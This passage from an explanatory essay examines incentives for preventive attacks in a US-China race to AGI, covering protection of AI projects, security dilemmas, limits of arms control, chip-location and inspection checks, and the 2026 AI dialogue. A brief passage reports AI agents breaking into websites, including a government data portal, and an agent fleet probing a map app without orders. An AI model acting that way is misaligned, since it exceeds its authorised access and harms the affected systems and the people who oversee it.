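Mueller advises a leading country not to exaggerate the military power AGI would bring, since a frightened rival may believe the exaggeration. The American government has limited control over such claims, because AI companies attract investors by predicting enormous changes. Mueller also warns that foreign governments give more weight to actions than to words, so modest speeches would have little effect on the Chinese government if American companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars to reach AGI first.

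Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy reduces the expected shift by preparing the United States to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes, rather than by trying to win the race or slow it down. Part of the strategy is to develop ways to counter hostile forces that use AI. If American forces could stop AI-controlled drones or AI-assisted hackers, a Chinese lead in AI would be less dangerous, and the United States would have less reason to attack to prevent one.

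China could reason the same way about its own defences. But some defences also help an attacker. A country with missile defences, for example, could strike first and then use them to stop the retaliation. China might therefore see American countermeasures as a threat unless they were clearly limited to defence.

### Making an attack fail or cost more

The other half of the Rideout strategy is to make the AI industry better able to survive disruption. This protection has an advantage over promises and threats because it is in place before the rival decides whether to attack, and it doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about what the leader will do later.

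Dividing a project between even two sites can make a rival prefer to wait. Suppose an attack on Alder's only site has an 80% chance of success, above the 75% at which Birch's government preferred to attack in the worked example. Alder then divides its work between two sites, either of which could carry on alone. If Birch still has an 80% chance against each site and the two attacks are independent, its chance of stopping both is 64%, and waiting becomes the better choice. The attacks might not be independent, though, because one corrupted software update could reach both sites.

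Mueller points out two further limits. An attacker can choose the weakest point, as Red Kraken did when it turned to suppliers. Protection also does not deter attacks in which the attacker has very little to lose. Suppose Birch's country would lose 0.65 from Alder's breakthrough and a failed attack would change nothing. If the attack itself would lose the country 0.2, it is worthwhile only with at least a 31% chance of success. For a cyberattack that would lose it 0.01, the threshold is about 1.5%, and few defences can push the chance of success below that.

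Easy attacks therefore have to become riskier for the attacker. Better attribution of attacks would help. Mueller considers it desirable without qualification, and unlike most of the measures, it strengthens deterrence without threatening a rival that does not attack. Mazarr wants the United States to keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to go unpunished, as both superpowers did with nuclear weapons. Threats of retaliation remain less believable against small covert attacks.

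Companies own most of the American AI industry and would bear much of the cost of protecting it. Mueller expects them to resist measures that slow their work unless they are convinced of the need. A government could pay for the measures or require them.

### The security dilemma in better protection

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe. Better protection of an AI project can have this effect, because guards, encrypted networks and background checks keep out spies as well as saboteurs.

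There is still a good case for protection. Mueller notes that most measures that protect an AI industry add little to a country's power to attack others. Rivals have less reason to sabotage a project that can survive it, and the project's own government has less reason to panic at the first sign of an intrusion. Strong security also keeps dangerous models away from criminals.

The case against tighter security is that a rival can no longer see how far the project has got, so it may assume the worst. The rival also loses the chance to steal the technology, which was one reason to expect that it could keep up. However, a leader would have trouble reassuring its rival by staying vulnerable. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is large, contains many duplicates and belongs to private companies, so the government couldn't easily keep all of it exposed.

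Suppose Birch's government thinks there is a 20% chance that Alder has made a secret breakthrough. Alder then moves its research behind much tighter security. Birch's government assumes that Alder would certainly do this after a breakthrough, and that there was a 40% chance it would do so without one, to keep out thieves. Its estimate of the chance of a breakthrough therefore rises to about 38% (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4)).

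In the earlier example, Birch's government would launch an attack that was certain to work if it put the chance of a breakthrough above 31%. Tighter security therefore gives it a reason to attack. But if security also cuts the attack's chance of success to 60%, attacking is worthwhile only when a breakthrough is at least 51% likely, so Birch's government holds back.

The most dangerous time may be the months when Alder is installing the new security measures. If Birch's government notices them during that time, its suspicion will already have risen to 38%, and the attack would still work.

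Tight security causes less alarm if most laboratories already have it. If 90% of laboratories without a breakthrough had equally tight security, seeing it at Alder would raise the estimated chance that Alder had a breakthrough only from 20% to about 22%. Companies would therefore do better to improve their security before anyone is close to a breakthrough than to do it suddenly when they have something to hide.

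Projects can also protect themselves with measures that hide less from rivals. Backup copies, spare power supplies and concrete roofs make a project harder to destroy without concealing what its models can do, whereas secret buildings and false information conceal a lot. A company could guard its weights closely and still publish test results for its best models, including those it hasn't released. Rivals could then learn something about the company's progress, but the weights would be no easier to steal.

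### Why arms control fits AI poorly

In their essay for the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI would be harder to limit by treaty than American and Soviet nuclear weapons were. Inspectors can check an agreement fairly easily if military and civilian uses of a technology look different, or if the technology is confined to a small part of the economy. AI meets neither condition, because the same program can manage a supply chain or a swarm of drones, and AI is spreading through both the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

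An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks, aircraft or banks. But an inspector trying to find out what an AI model is for might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it. That could reveal both military weaknesses and commercial secrets, so Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA.

One proposal is to make military uses of AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. Rockets are a precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they kept their missiles in hardened underground silos but still launched satellites from above ground on liquid-fuelled rockets. They did this for practical reasons, but it also made missiles easy to tell apart from space rockets.

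Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Military AI might carry a cryptographic mark, run on special hardware or stay on separate networks. Members would check one another's compliance and deny military AI technology to countries that ignored the rules.

Companies might have commercial reasons to join. Governments are large customers and could buy only from members. Companies might also fear exclusion, as American chemical firms did when they stood to lose up to $600 million a year outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could also make compliance cheaper by providing detection tools or enforcement that companies can't provide themselves.

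The proposal has two weaknesses as a way to prevent attacks on AI projects. It would help a government recognise an AI-controlled missile, but not tell whether a commercial laboratory had automated its research. Vaynman and Volpe warn that AI could cut the time needed to convert civilian systems to military use from months to hours, so a system labelled harmless today might not be harmless next week.

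The other weakness is that the conditions they set for a cartel are also those in which a preventive attack is least tempting. They think a cartel is possible only if members can't keep a secret advantage for long, cheating brings only a limited gain, and the first country to reach AGI can't use it to eliminate its rivals. If governments came to expect a decisive advantage, the cartel would probably fail when they most needed it.

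### What inspectors could find out

Checks on AI projects could be useful even without a full treaty. Three kinds would provide different information, and each would reveal something the leading project might prefer to hide.

| Check | What it could show | What it would miss | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it, and for what | The sites that an attacker would want to hit |
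| Data-centre inspection | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | What the software is doing | The layout and weak points of the site |
| Outside evaluation | What a model can do | Models that the company keeps back | How far the project has got |

A chip could show its approximate location by replying to a coded message from a trusted computer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within five milliseconds, it can be at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip secretly moved from Malaysia to China couldn't answer in time. A chip could seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it couldn't seem closer.

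Checking the location of chips would help to detect smuggling, but a Chinese company could still rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The location data would also help a rival to choose targets. Alder's government might accept the checks to show that it had no hidden data centres, then worry that Birch's government could use the data to plan an attack.

Inspectors inside a data centre could count the chips and measure their electricity use to confirm that the site wasn't larger than its owner had declared. It would be much harder to confirm that nobody was using it for automated research. An automated researcher is a running copy of a model, so from outside it may look much like a copy answering customers' questions. To tell them apart, inspectors might need to read the model's instructions and results, which brings back the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe. Researchers are looking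 for technical ways to check this without revealing everything, but both sides would have to trust the equipment.

Outside evaluators could test an unreleased model and report only whether it could do the work of a research engineer without help. This comes closest to telling a rival what it most wants to know, and the company wouldn't have to publish its methods. But the evaluators could miss a better model that the company hadn't shown them, or improvements made after the test. China would also have to trust the evaluators, whom it might suspect of working for the American government.

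All of these checks calm a rival only if the results are reassuring. An alarming result would remove the doubt that had kept the rival from attacking. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how to respond to one, for example with a pause or shared access. Otherwise, the leader might stop cooperating shortly before the inspections mattered most.

### Promises not to exploit a lead

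A leader could promise never to use AI to overthrow a rival's government or disarm it, but the commitment problem makes such a promise hard to believe. When Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026, he said there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That assurance did not cover their successors.

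Even a promise that a rival doubts may help prevent an attack. In the earlier example of the three claims, Birch's government attacked when it considered each claim 70% likely, which gave a combined chance of 34%. If a promise lowered only the last claim, that Alder's country would use its advantage to destroy others, from 70% to 60%, the combined chance would fall to 29%, below the government's 31% threshold for attacking. But the promise would prevent the attack only because this government was already close to holding back.

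Mueller adds that a promise is more convincing if the other side could punish the leader for breaking it. Nuclear weapons already provide some of that ability. Continuing trade might provide more, if both countries would lose a lot by ending it.

Delaney raises the idea of building such limits into the models. A company might, for example, train its models to refuse to help attack another country's nuclear forces, and let outsiders test whether they refused. A future president who wanted to break the promise would have to order engineers to retrain the models. This would take time, and some engineers might object or warn the public.

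However, anyone who holds the weights can remove such limits. Alder could also show inspectors a restricted model and keep an unrestricted copy for its armed forces. A rival would need to check every powerful model and know that no others existed. Alder's government might not want the limits either, because an AI that refuses to plan a first strike could also refuse to help defend against one.

### Steps taken in 2026

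The United States and China took a first official step at a summit in Washington in September 2026, agreeing to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost the same except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials had already discussed AI during trade consultations that month, which may be why both announcements include the phrase "next exchange".

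The White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US and China also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

Before Trump and Xi met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping humans in control and setting up the direct channel. The two leaders discussed AI at their meeting on 19 November, but it is unclear whether this counted as the promised exchange or whether the incident channel is working.

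Accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed differ in detail. Bessent said both leaders accepted that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi called more generally for AI to be kept under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told NBC they had agreed that at least minimal safeguards were valuable. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

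The incident channel could be useful if an AI agent broke into another country's systems without orders. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. Both countries have had relevant cases. OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In October, security researchers reported that a fleet of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had sought information from a map app. Tencent said the activity came from tests of other companies' models and that it had found no deliberate targeting, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026).

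A phone call alone might not convince a rival that an attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The caller would be more convincing if it could immediately shut down the agents and hand over records of what they had done. The investor Stephen Wu also asks whether the agreement defines an "incident", which could mean anything from a stolen model to a market crash, and who would answer the call on each side.

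The agreement on human control could slow down a war once it started, but it would be difficult to verify and does not address who wins the race to AGI. It might reassure a government that fears an imminent automated attack, but it would be less reassuring to one that fears being helpless in two years.

### Whether Beijing or Washington would be reassured

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. Chinese companies rent some of their chips abroad, so the restrictions could lengthen America's lead. So in November Beijing received both a friendly message about managing AI risks and a measure that could increase the shift in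 power it expects.

The American government intends the restrictions to keep advanced technology from China's armed forces, and a longer lead might also give American companies more time to work on safety. But China's leaders have to consider what the United States could do with the lead as well as what it says the lead is for.

Washington also seems unlikely to feel reassured enough to slow down. Trump has repeatedly rejected calls to hold back American AI because he thinks doing so could help China. He told CBS that he didn't mind safeguards but didn't want to end up in "a deep second position". He also said China had no safeguards except what Xi decided. Khaleej Times notes that China has complex rules on the use of AI. But Washington wouldn't learn much about a secret military project from rules for Chinese products.

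Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes it easier for him to approve talks. This suggests that talks are most likely while the leading country feels safe, and could suffer if China caught up. Chan also thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Companies can take some steps without waiting for a treaty. Some Chinese companies are deliberately reducing their models' hacking abilities, according to Khaleej Times. When they publish a model's weights, American and British agencies can test whether its abilities have been reduced, so this step is easier to verify than most government promises. The tests can't rule out a more capable, unreleased version.

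A company could also promise to slow down its research. If Alder did so, its competitors at home might take the lead unless they made and kept the same promise. Alder's government might also order it to speed up again in a crisis. Unless outsiders could inspect Alder's work, Birch's government would find it hard to tell whether Alder had slowed down or had only stopped announcing its results.
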